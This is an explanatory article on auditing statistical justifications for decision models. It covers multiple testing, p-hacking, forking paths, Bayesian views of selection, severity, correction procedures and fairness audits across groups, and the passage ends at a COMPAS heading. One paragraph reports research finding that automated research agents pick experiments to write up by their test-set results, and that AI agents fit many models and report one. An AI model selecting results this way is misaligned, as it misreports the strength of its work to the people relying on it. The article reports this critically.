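# Auditing justifications found by searching over many features

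## How searching many features produces a justification

Banks, employers, hospitals and AI companies use models to make or influence decisions about people, and regulators, courts and customers ask them to defend those models. These organizations usually cite a result, such as that a variable predicts the outcome, a fairness score is close to zero, or the model passed a safety test. A *justification* is a reported result that someone offers as the reason a decision rule is accurate, fair, safe or necessary. Auditing a justification means checking the arithmetic and finding out how its author chose which result to report. An author who tried many features, groups, models or analyses before choosing has carried out a *search*, and the resulting number may not support the same conclusion as it would if it came from a single analysis.

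An imaginary lender refuses loans to people who often change their phone provider. When a regulator asks why, the lender reports that among 500 past borrowers this variable correlates with default at 0.15, with a p-value below 0.001. Both figures are correct, but the lender doesn't mention that its analyst checked 1,000 variables and that this one had the strongest correlation.

### The statistical terms

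A *feature* is any measured property of a case that a model could use, such as income or the number of phone contracts. A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns features into an action, such as "refuse anyone with more than four contracts in five years". The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect. For the lender, it is that phone contracts and default are unrelated.

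The *p-value* measures how badly the data fit that assumption. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05. The words "every other assumption" matter for an audit because one of those assumptions is that nobody picked the result for its p-value, and the lender's analyst did.

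Even people with years of training misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found this and related errors in every group. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), itself an article about the misuse of p-values, opens by describing p as the probability that a result comes from random variation, a version of the same misreading.

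A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Over many valid applications, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The lender's interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.24. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a real effect of a stated size. *Held-out data* are data excluded from the search and used only to test its result.

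### What pure noise produces

Suppose that none of the 1,000 variables has anything to do with default. Each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m .$$

If no variable has a real effect and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% with 20 independent tests. With 1,000 tests, a false positive is almost certain, and the analyst should expect about 50 "significant" variables. That average holds even when the variables are correlated, but correlation makes the count vary more from one dataset to the next.

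The analyst reports the best variable and not a random one of the 50, so the more useful question is how good the best one looks. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived the distribution of the largest chance correlation between an outcome and a pool of unrelated features. In the simplest case, where the features are also uncorrelated with each other, the number of cases times the square of the largest correlation behaves like the largest of 1,000 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. A single draw lands further than 3.39 from zero with probability 0.0007, and the chance that none of 1,000 draws does so is about one half. The typical largest correlation among 500 cases is therefore

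$$\frac{3.39}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.15 .$$

This is the lender's headline figure. Its tiny p-value doesn't support it either, since we should expect about one in 1,000 useless variables to have p below 0.001. The confidence interval excludes zero and misses the true value. Its 95% guarantee applies only to questions fixed in advance, not to a variable selected because it had the strongest result.

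The size of the illusion depends on the sample size and on how freely the analyst can search. The best of 1,000 noise variables typically correlates with the outcome at about 0.33 with 100 cases, but only about 0.05 with 5,000. The correlation can be much higher if the analyst may combine variables. By the same formula, the best combination of five noise variables reaches roughly 0.3 with 500 cases. Fan and colleagues give an example from real gene data on 90 people, where a standard fitting method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements and produced a correlation of 0.92 between fitted and actual values. They argue that this result should be compared with the distribution of best fits from choosing 25 measurements out of 47,292 that are unrelated to the outcome. A result that does not beat the 90th or 95th percentile of that distribution is, in their terms, a "spurious discovery".

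Phone contracts may still be relevant to default, since a weak but real predictor could also rank first with a correlation of 0.15. An auditor cannot distinguish a real predictor from noise by that correlation alone, but can test it on fresh data. In a held-out sample of another 500 borrowers, a noise variable has the usual 5% chance of reaching significance, while a variable with a true correlation of 0.15 has about a 92% chance. Where no fresh data exist, an auditor can use correction methods, which tighten the significance threshold as the number of tests grows, or selective inference, which adjusts p-values and intervals to account for using the same data to choose the hypothesis and test it.

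### What people search, and who does the searching

In fairness work, the comparable search is over groups rather than features. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a hypothetical credit algorithm that was right 75% of the time. The algorithm was designed to have no bias on any attribute. Yet two invented applicants could each find an attribute on which the algorithm seemed biased against their own group, and an outsider who wanted to defend it could point to attributes with no gap between groups.

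A developer can also search over trained models, for example by training the same system 200 times with different random starting points and reporting the model with the best test score.

The last thing that can be searched over is the method of analysis or scoring, while the model and data stay fixed. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients use, then scored it by race on twelve fairness metrics. Four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people. A larger sample shrinks the chance gaps that a search over groups can find, but two metrics that measure different things can keep disagreeing however much data there is. Meding and Hagendorff also simulated an algorithm whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, and three of the metrics still showed no bias.

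The search is often done by a model rather than by a developer with something to sell. The method that picked 25 gene measurements out of 47,292 did so without anyone looking at the candidates. AI agents also choose the analysis. In an experiment described in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and picked one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that run research projects from idea to finished paper, and found that both use test-set results to decide which experiments to write up. Both favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak. A test set used to select experiments is no longer held-out data, even if the paper calls it that.

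Auditors search too, and one who checks a perfectly even-handed model for disparities across 1,000 groups will find about 50 that are statistically significant at the 5% level and can publish the worst. Meding and Hagendorff point out that a critic of a model's fairness gains from a significant gap, while a company gains from a non-significant one.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The lender's correlation could serve as support for quite different statements, and it supports them unequally.

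The claim that the feature predicts the outcome is about borrowers, and held-out data can test it. The size of the effect matters as much as its statistical significance. Even a real correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in default.

The claim that *the feature drives the model's decision* is about the model, so no amount of data on who defaulted can establish it. The lender's model might give phone contracts almost no weight and refuse people because of their postcode. To test the claim, an auditor has to change the feature, hold the rest of the application fixed, and see whether the decision changes. A model can also rely heavily on a variable that predicts nothing.

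Non-significant results mislead most when they are used to claim that there is no harmful disparity or no unsafe behaviour, because a small enough study will usually produce one. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of applicants in one group and 30% in another, and an auditor samples 100 from each. The usual test has a power of about 37%, so the auditor will miss the ten-point gap more often than not. As Greenland and colleagues point out, a p-value above 0.05 means that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, but the same data would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. To support the claim, the auditor needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any gap that would matter. Similarly, a model that gives no dangerous answer to 300 randomly drawn prompts could still, at the 95% confidence level, give one to as many as one in 100 prompts.

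When a developer claims that no better alternative was available, the search itself is the evidence. A lender that tried three models and found none fairer at the same accuracy has shown very little, while one that tried thousands in good faith has shown much more. The auditor's worry is therefore that the developer searched too little, whereas with a claim of prediction the worry is that the developer searched too much.

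### P-hacking and the garden of forking paths

So far the analyst has run every test and kept the best. Psychologists call this *p-hacking*, and they found that even a little of it can produce many false positives. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and allowed the researcher four common choices. Measuring two related outcomes and reporting whichever worked was enough alone to raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Alone, adding ten more people per condition when the first test failed raised it to 7.7%, the option to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. Using all four raised it to 61%. To demonstrate the problem, they also ran a real experiment on 20 students and reported, with p = 0.040, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made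 people nearly a year and a half younger.

The same three psychologists later argued, in *Psychology's Renaissance* (2017), that p-hacking explains why nearly all published psychology studies succeeded when most studies were too small to detect the effects they looked for. The usual explanation was that researchers did not publish their failed studies. Nelson and colleagues think that researchers mostly did publish them, after trying further analyses until one worked. They see no need to assume dishonesty, and they wrote in their 2011 paper that the behaviour does not come from malicious intent. An analyst choosing among several defensible options tends to believe sincerely that the one that gave a result is the right one.

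Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, took the argument a step further: the problem can arise when the analyst runs only one test. They distinguish four procedures. Write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for the choices an analysis requires, such as which cases to exclude or which subgroup to examine. In the lender's terms:

- T(y): only one possible test exists, and the analyst runs it.
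- T(y; φ): many tests are possible, but the analyst fixes φ before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the analyst looks at the data, makes sensible choices in response, and runs one test. Phone contracts turn out to be heavily skewed, so she takes logarithms. There are few borrowers under 25, so she leaves them out.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best.

The function φ(y) is a *selection rule*, the procedure, written down or not, that turned the data into the choice of what to report. A p-value describes what would have happened with other data, and with other data the analyst would have made different choices. Her single test can therefore have the same inflated error rate as a deliberate search through many tests. Gelman and Loken write that researchers who hear this criticism think they are accused of running many tests and keeping the best. They truthfully reply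 that they ran only one, but that doesn't mean they chose it in advance.

Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to fault an analyst for tests she never ran. They answer that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred. They also say that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Forking paths are therefore less of a problem for a lender with millions of accounts and a strong predictor than for one with 500 borrowers and a correlation of 0.15.

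American Scientist recounts a case in which a sincere analysis misled badly. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. Based on the first estimate, the second study had a 99% chance of detecting the link, but its p-value was 0.59.

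A full log of the analyses is not enough for an audit. In 2016 the American Statistical Association said that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that one also needs to know what the researchers would have done had the data been different. Even if the lender's log has a single entry, the lender could have chosen that analysis by an unwritten rule that would have selected another one on different data.

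## Whether a search weakens the evidence for what it finds

A search does not alter a correlation that someone has already computed. Phone contracts correlate with default at 0.15 among the lender's 500 borrowers whether the analyst looked at one variable or at 1,000, so an auditor needs a reason to trust the figure less after hearing about the other 999. The usual reason is this argument:

1. The lender reported the result because it looked good.
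2. A wide search makes such a report likely even if the claim is false.
3. A report that is likely whether the claim is true or false is weak evidence for it.
4. Therefore the same number is worth less after a search.

Many critics object to the step from premises about a report to a conclusion about a number. They hold that the data are the evidence, and that the lender's reasons for mentioning the data can't make that evidence stronger or weaker.

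### The argument in numbers

A smaller example has 20 features instead of 1,000. Before anyone looks at the data, there is a 10% probability that exactly one of them predicts default and a 90% probability that none does. These are the *prior probabilities*. A feature that predicts default passes its test 80% of the time, a useless one passes 5% of the time, and the tests are independent. Bayes' rule updates the prior odds of a claim by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

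Suppose first that the lender had a theory that only phone contracts, out of the 20 features, could matter, and named them before seeing any data. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, and the probability from 10% to 64%.

Now suppose that there was no theory, the lender tested all 20, and the auditor learns only that some feature passed. If no feature is real, at least one still passes 64% of the time. If one is real, at least one passes 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

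$$\frac{1 - 0.20 \times 0.95^{19}}{1 - 0.95^{20}} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.64} \approx 1.4 ,$$

and the probability rises from 10% to about 14%. Even that is only the probability that a real feature exists somewhere among the 20. If the lender picked at random from the features that passed, the probability that the reported one is real is about 8%.

The second premise depends on how easy the test is to pass. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At that threshold, at least one of twenty useless features passes only about 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "some feature passed" rises back to 9, and the probability that a real feature exists rises to 50%. However, a real feature now passes about 41% of the time, down from 80%.

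### Objections to a stricter threshold

That drawback is half of Rothman's case against adjusting in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), which *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls the clearest objection to the practice. Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, pointed out that fewer false alarms about useless variables mean more misses among the real ones. He also argued that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation to consider for whatever a researcher observes, and that this contradicts the premise of empirical science that nature follows regular laws.

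Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction does not need a universal null. It limits the chance of any false finding even when some features really are associated with the outcome, so it supports statements about each feature separately. Treating chance as the first explanation seems unreasonable for an epidemiologist who measured a few exposures because there was reason to suspect them, but it is much more reasonable for a lender who tested every column in a database.

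Rubin (2024) raises a different objection in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*. He imagines a researcher who tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. If she wants to claim that attitudes differ for *at least one* science, she has had three chances to be wrong and must correct for them. If she claims only that attitudes to biology differ, she used one test for one claim, and her risk of wrongly rejecting that null hypothesis is 5%. Rubin thinks this holds even for millions of such claims made side by side. He calculates that 20 tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, but calls this irrelevant to each individual claim.

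Rubin is right that a useless phone-contract variable has a 5% chance of passing whatever happens to the other 19. That figure would describe each of the lender's results if the lender reported all 20, but the lender reported only one and chose it because it passed. If all 20 features are useless, every report that reaches the auditor this way is wrong. Rubin's rule also has an odd consequence. If the p-value for biology had been 0.03, it would have been above the corrected threshold for three tests, which is about 0.017. The researcher could have claimed that attitudes to biology differ, but not that attitudes to at least one science differ, even though the first claim implies the second.

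### The likelihood principle

The most radical objection rejects error rates as measures of evidence. In *The likelihood principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) defend the view that an experiment's evidence about an unknown quantity lies entirely in the *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. P-values, significance levels and confidence levels also depend on data that might have occurred but did not, so Berger and Wolpert accept that most standard measures of evidence must be abandoned.

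On this view, premises 2 and 3 are about the wrong event. "Some feature passed" has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, but the auditor knows specifically that phone contracts passed. That result is 16 times as probable if phone contracts are a real predictor as if they are a useless one, however many other features the lender tried.

Critics answer with cases where ignoring the procedure looks absurd. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, describes an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. With normally distributed data, the experimenter is certain to succeed eventually, even if the true value is zero. Defenders of the principle reply that, if the true value is zero, the likelihood ratio in favour of an alternative fixed in advance has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever reaching 16, however long the experimenter continues.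 This reply is only partial, because the limit no longer holds if the experimenter can choose the alternative after seeing the data. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) extends the criticism to this case, where the experimenter searches for the alternative that fits best.

### What a Bayesian needs to know about the search

*Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes a 1994 passage in which the statistician Philip Dawid argues that Bayesians need not correct for selection. His reason is that a *posterior* probability, the one that results from updating on the data, already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the question before or after looking at them.

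That is correct for someone who has all the data. For an auditor who doesn't, the effect of the search depends on how the features are related. The table gives the probability that phone contracts are real, given that they passed, for three kinds of feature pool. In the middle column, the lender again picks at random from the features that passed.

| The pool of 20 features | Auditor sees one test, of a feature picked at random beforehand | Auditor sees one pass and knows the lender chose it from 20 tests | Auditor sees all 20 results, and only this feature passed |
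|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that one feature is real, and it could be any of them | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Each feature has its own independent 10% chance | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Even odds that the pool is good (each feature has a 20% chance) or worthless (no feature is real) | 64% | 49% | 11% |

If the chances are independent, the search makes no difference, because the other 19 results carry no information about phone contracts. An auditor loses nothing by not seeing them. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that several studies of Dawid's paradox traced it to this assumption of independence. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, gives the same explanation for a comparison of ten treatments, where one treatment's results provide no information about another's. He suggests a hierarchical model, which also uses the data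 to estimate what the treatments are like as a group, and says that this partly restores the intuition that selection matters.

The bottom row is a simple model of that kind. Nineteen failures are strong evidence that the pool is worthless, so the probability for phone contracts falls from 64% to 11%. An auditor who knows only that there was a search has to average over what the other results might have been, and gets 49%. Harville (2022) questions the claim in his title, *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, and recommends that Bayesians condition on the selection explicitly.

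The figures in the top row are low in every column, including the one with no search, which complicates the original argument. Without the lender's theory, which had put the whole 10% on phone contracts, each feature starts at 0.5%. So the fall from 64% to 8% in the worked example came almost entirely from losing the theory rather than from the search. The two problems are easy to confuse because people who search widely usually have no particular reason to expect the feature they end up with.

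Repeating one test weakens the evidence more than trying many features does. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a result by Mandel and Rinott about experiments that become known only if they produce at least two successes. A Bayesian can ignore this filter if each experiment has its own independent success rate, but has to allow for it if all the experiments share one rate. The lender would be in the second situation if it tested phone contracts on new samples of borrowers until one sample gave a pass, then submitted only that sample. A pass is bound to occur eventually, so learning that one occurred has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 16.

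### Shrinkage instead of correction

If the other results are informative about the winner, an analyst can use them to adjust the estimate itself. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend this in place of corrected p-values. Their *multilevel model* treats the true effects in different groups as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. It then pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average (*shrinkage*), with the strongest pull on the noisiest estimates.

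In the simplest version, all groups have the same standard error σ_y and the true effects have standard deviation σ_θ. The z-score for the difference between two groups, meaning the difference divided by its standard error, then becomes

$$z_{\text{multilevel}} = z_{\text{classical}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}} .$$

If the standard error is 10 points and the true effects vary by 5 points, the multiplier is 0.45. A statistically significant classical z-score of 2.4 then drops to about 1.1. If the true effects vary a lot, the multiplier is close to 1 and the model barely changes the comparison.

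Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with coaching for a college admissions test at eight schools. The school with the best result had an estimated gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The multilevel estimate for the same school was 11 points. They then simulated 1,000 versions of the study in which the true effects differed only slightly between schools. Ordinary comparisons produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model produced at least one in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.

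Shrinkage does not always make an analyst more cautious. In a comparison of average mathematics scores across US states, where real differences are large, a multilevel model supported more confident claims than a standard correction did. Shrinkage therefore addresses Rothman's complaint about missed effects better than a Bonferroni correction can.

The "usually" in Gelman and colleagues' title allows for exceptions that matter for audits. They discuss a study which found that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015, and count 20 comparisons that its author could plausibly have made. They concede that classical corrections "may not be such a bad idea" in this case, because real differences in sex ratio are tiny and the null hypothesis is nearly true. Their method also assumes that nobody knows in advance which effects should be larger. That is plausible for eight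 schools running the same programme, but much less so for a lender's database that includes both income and the number of phone contracts. Gelman and colleagues admit that it is hard to build a suitable model for such mixed collections.

Researchers now cite the argument as a reason to skip corrections. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, made no corrections, on the grounds that its models pooled information across participants and across the conclusions they judged. This pooling shrinks differences among participants or among conclusions, but not a difference between two experimental conditions unless the model pools the conditions too. An auditor should therefore check which effects the model pooled.

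Shrinkage also requires the results that were not selected. The model could shrink the estimate from 28 to 11 because it used the results from the other seven schools. An auditor who receives only the 28 cannot estimate how much the schools vary and would have to assume a figure.

### Severity, prediction and accommodation

Mayo, a philosopher of science, rejects the likelihood principle and defends the original argument without prior probabilities. She holds that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a *severe test*. To pass, the hypothesis must fit the data, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

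One of her examples is a study that compares breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 outcomes and reports only the one with a p-value of about 0.05. If the researchers had picked that outcome beforehand, the test would have had a 5% chance of a false alarm and a severity of 0.95. Because they searched all 20 outcomes, they had a 64% chance of finding something to report even if every difference was due to chance, and the severity drops to 0.36. Severity describes how well the test guarded against mistaking a chance difference for a real one, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

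Mayo thinks reusing data can be acceptable, depending on how often the whole procedure, including the choice of hypothesis, would produce a false claim. Someone measuring a desk uses the same reading both to form and to support the hypothesis that the desk is 150 centimetres wide. Nobody objects, because a good tape measure rarely gives a false answer. Identifying a criminal by a DNA match works in the same way. A search with the Bonferroni threshold also does well by this standard, since at least one of 20 useless features passes only 5% of the time.

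This is her answer to a long dispute among philosophers over *prediction*, where someone uses a theory to forecast data, and *accommodation*, where someone builds a theory to fit data they already have. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of one dataset along with the real pattern. A lender who chose phone contracts after looking at the data could guard against this, for instance by testing the rule on held-out data.

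They also doubt that severity can tell good accommodation from bad. By Mayo's account, they read her criterion in two ways. On the first reading, the desk measurement fails because the tape would have fitted some length whatever the desk's size. On the second, the hunted outcome passes because its severity is calculated as if the researchers had named it first. Mayo replies that both calculations are wrong, because the relevant figure is how often the procedure outputs a *false* hypothesis, which is rare for the tape measure and common for the hunt.

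That reply seems right, but an auditor can calculate the figure of 0.36 only by knowing that there were 20 tests, and a developer who ran 20 may mention only three. Mayo accepts that nobody can always calculate severity, and holds that the person making the claim must show that the test was good.

### Two developers with the same rule and the same data

Suppose Ada and Ben submit the same lending rule, based on phone contracts, and support it with data on the same borrowers. Ada named the rule before she saw the data. Ben tested all 20 features and kept the one that passed.

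If the auditor has the full data, she can rerun all 20 tests, and she finds that only phone contracts pass. Under the likelihood principle, the two submissions contain identical evidence. For Mayo they still differ, because Ada's test had a severity of 0.95 and Ben's 0.36. For a Bayesian, whether they differ depends on why Ada chose phone contracts.

For the pool in the top row of the table, if Ada drew the name out of a hat, the probability that the rule is real is 8% for both her and Ben. If she had the theory from the worked example, the probability is 64%. That theory is about borrowers, not Ada, so once the auditor accepts it, Ben's rule is also 64% likely to be real. If Ada doesn't give her reasons and the auditor thinks she is equally likely to have used the theory or the hat, the probability is about 48%. Naming the rule early is evidence that Ada knew something. Ben could offer a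 theory too, but he could have made it up to fit the result.

An auditor who can see every result has little reason to treat this rule differently because of Ben's method, apart from what she can learn about the theory from Ada's choice. Mayo would disagree because she thinks a poor procedure is a defect in the individual case, not just in the long run. A regulator deciding which procedures to allow has a stronger reason to side with Mayo, since lenders who search as Ben did will find a rule to submit in 64% of pools that contain nothing real.

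If the auditor receives only the phone-contract column, the difference is larger and doesn't depend on a theory. In the bottom row, where the pool may be good or worthless, Ada's pass gives 64% and Ben's gives 49% if he admits to the search. Ben's figure would fall to 11% if the auditor could see that the other 19 features had failed. Ben therefore gains by claiming that he, too, named the rule in advance.

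*State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who lies in this way and quotes the view that lying would be like fabricating results. It also points out that this reaction makes sense only if prediction supports a theory better than accommodation does. When the auditor has only one column, Ben's lie does resemble fabrication, because it hides 19 results that would have changed her conclusion.

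A dated record of the rule would not settle the matter. Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that early writers on prediction commonly defined it by timing, while others ask whether anyone used the data to build the hypothesis. Ben could look at the data, register the rule the next morning and run the official test in the afternoon. Ada could register 20 rules in 20 sealed envelopes and open only the one that came true. The auditor needs to know who had access to the data before the rule was registered, and how many other rules the same developer registered.

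## Testing many groups for disparities

In a fairness audit, the auditor divides the people a finished model has assessed by race, sex, age or other attributes, and searches the groups for a *disparity*, which is the difference between a group's error rate or selection rate and a stated reference value, such as the rate for everyone. With enough groups, the auditor will find a disparity by chance even in a fair model, so auditors usually correct for the number of tests. But a correction strict enough to prevent false alarms can also hide a real disparity, which benefits the developer.

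### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose an auditor compares a lender's refusal rate in five groups with its overall rate and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20. Without a correction, four are significant at the 5% level. The five tests are her *family of comparisons*, the set of tests over which she wants to control an error rate. The table shows the threshold each p-value must meet under three common procedures.

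| p-value, smallest first | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Disparities found** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This controls the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. If five tests each have a 1% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

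Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer disparities. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Here that p-value is 0.03. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that three of the five groups have no disparity. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of those three, it has passed at most two other groups, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. A false finding therefore requires at least one of the three groups' p-values to fall below 0.05/3, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

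The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the groups with the k smallest p-values. If no group has a disparity, the false share is 100% whenever the auditor reports anything, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate and the procedure is as protective as Bonferroni. When some disparities are real, the procedure allows more false findings than Bonferroni but misses fewer real ones. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial copy of it, control the same rate when an analyst selects features.

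A false discovery rate applies to the whole list of flagged groups. If an auditor flags 20 groups at a rate of 10%, she should expect no more than about two false flags, but those could easily include the most shocking entry. A journalist who reports that entry alone can't say it has only a 10% chance of being false.

### Who chooses the family

All three procedures take the number of tests as given, so whoever sets that number can change the result. Suppose the lender adds 129 attributes that nobody suspects of being linked to a disparity, such as whether an applicant was born in an even month. The Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.05/134, or about 0.0004, and even the group with a p-value of 0.001 is no longer significant. A critic can instead publish a separate report on each of the five groups. Each report then includes only one test, so the threshold is 0.05, and four of the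 five groups show a significant disparity.

An auditor can also exploit Benjamini-Hochberg by adding comparisons in which everyone already knows there is a huge disparity. Suppose the smallest of five p-values is 0.035 and the other four are above 0.05. The procedure yields no discoveries, because 0.035 is above its threshold of 0.01. If the auditor adds 15 such comparisons, the 0.035 becomes the sixteenth smallest of 20. Its threshold rises to 0.04, and it counts as a discovery.

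As with Rubin's three sciences, the family of tests should match the claim. An auditor who set out to test only for racial disparities does not have to count tests of birth months, but this reasoning is convincing only if the auditor chose the question before seeing the data. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing framework for clinical risk models, therefore specifies one measure and one set of comparisons in advance, applies Benjamini-Hochberg to those comparisons, and treats everything else it reports as descriptive. Meding and Hagendorff also recommend choosing the sensitive attributes before the analysis, based on ethical principles and regulation. A regulator is better placed to make these choices than the developer or its critics, because both of them want a particular answer.

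### An audit that uses the overlap between groups

Women, women under 25 and white women under 25 share many members, so an unusual sample will affect all three estimates. The Bonferroni correction adjusts for three separate chances of error, regardless of this overlap. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) developed an audit that takes the overlap into account. It requires only the model's predictions and the real outcomes for a set of held-out cases, not access to the model.

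They define the disparity of a group G as

$$\epsilon(G) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid G] - \theta ,$$

where L scores the model's output for one person and θ is the reference value. To audit false alarms, for example, L is 1 if the model wrongly calls a person high risk and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the average of L over everyone who turned out not to be a risk. The audit then runs as follows:

1. Estimate the disparity of every group from the held-out data.
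2. Draw a new dataset of the same size by sampling people from the held-out data with replacement (a *bootstrap* sample), and estimate every disparity again.
3. Record how far each new estimate lies above the original one, and keep only the largest deviation over all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 90% of the largest deviations stay below.
5. Subtract that value from every group's original estimate to get a lower bound on its disparity.

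If the largest error over all groups is smaller than the value from step 4, so is every other error. The bounds are therefore *simultaneous*, meaning that in large samples there is a 90% chance that they all hold at once. Upper bounds work the same way.

This simple version gives every group bounds as wide as those of the smallest groups. The estimate for a group of five people can change by 40 points between bootstrap samples, so the largest deviation nearly always comes from one of the smallest groups. Cherian and Candès's first fix is to multiply each deviation by roughly p_G², where p_G is the group's share of the data, before taking the maximum. If t is the resulting 90% value, the lower bound for a group is its estimate minus t/p_G².

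This makes the correction too large for small groups. A group with 1% of the data gets a correction 100 times as large as a group with 10%, although its sampling error is only about three times as large. They therefore rescale the deviations again so that the correction is proportional to the sampling error for groups above a minimum share of the data, which was 1% in their experiments. Below that minimum, halving a group's size still makes the correction four times as large.

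In one simulation with 1,600 cases, the unscaled bounds cleared 38% of the groups whose error was acceptably low, and the rescaled bounds cleared 74%. However, the guarantee applies only to large samples. With 200 cases in the same simulation, the rescaled 90% bounds all held at once in only 81% of trials.

### Certifying groups and flagging groups

Cherian and Candès use simultaneous bounds to *certify* that the model treats particular groups acceptably. People will rely on the certificate for their own group. If an auditor certified 50 groups at a false discovery rate of 10%, up to five certificates could be wrong on average, and members of those groups would find it harder to complain. The auditor therefore has to limit the chance of even one false certificate.

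For *flagging* groups that may have a harmful disparity, Cherian and Candès think controlling the false discovery rate is enough, because a false flag does less damage. For each group, they compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its disparity is within a tolerance, then apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values. They prove that this works in large samples if the groups do not overlap or if L is always 0 or 1. The proof assumes the reference value is known, but they expect the method to work even when it is not. They recommend that an auditor who finds groups by searching the data search one half and test the groups on the other.

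A false flag does little damage only when it leads to nothing more than a closer look. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use separate tests for early warnings and for declaring violations, because a formal declaration can harm an organization. In one simulation, they audited 26 groups of about 38 people each, all exactly at the tolerance. The formal test, combined with Benjamini-Hochberg, falsely flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while their most sensitive screening test falsely flagged at least one in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the formal test caught 29% of the violations and the screening test caught 59%. A flag from the screening test is a good reason to collect more data on a group, but a regulator could not base a fine on it.

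### The COMPAS audit

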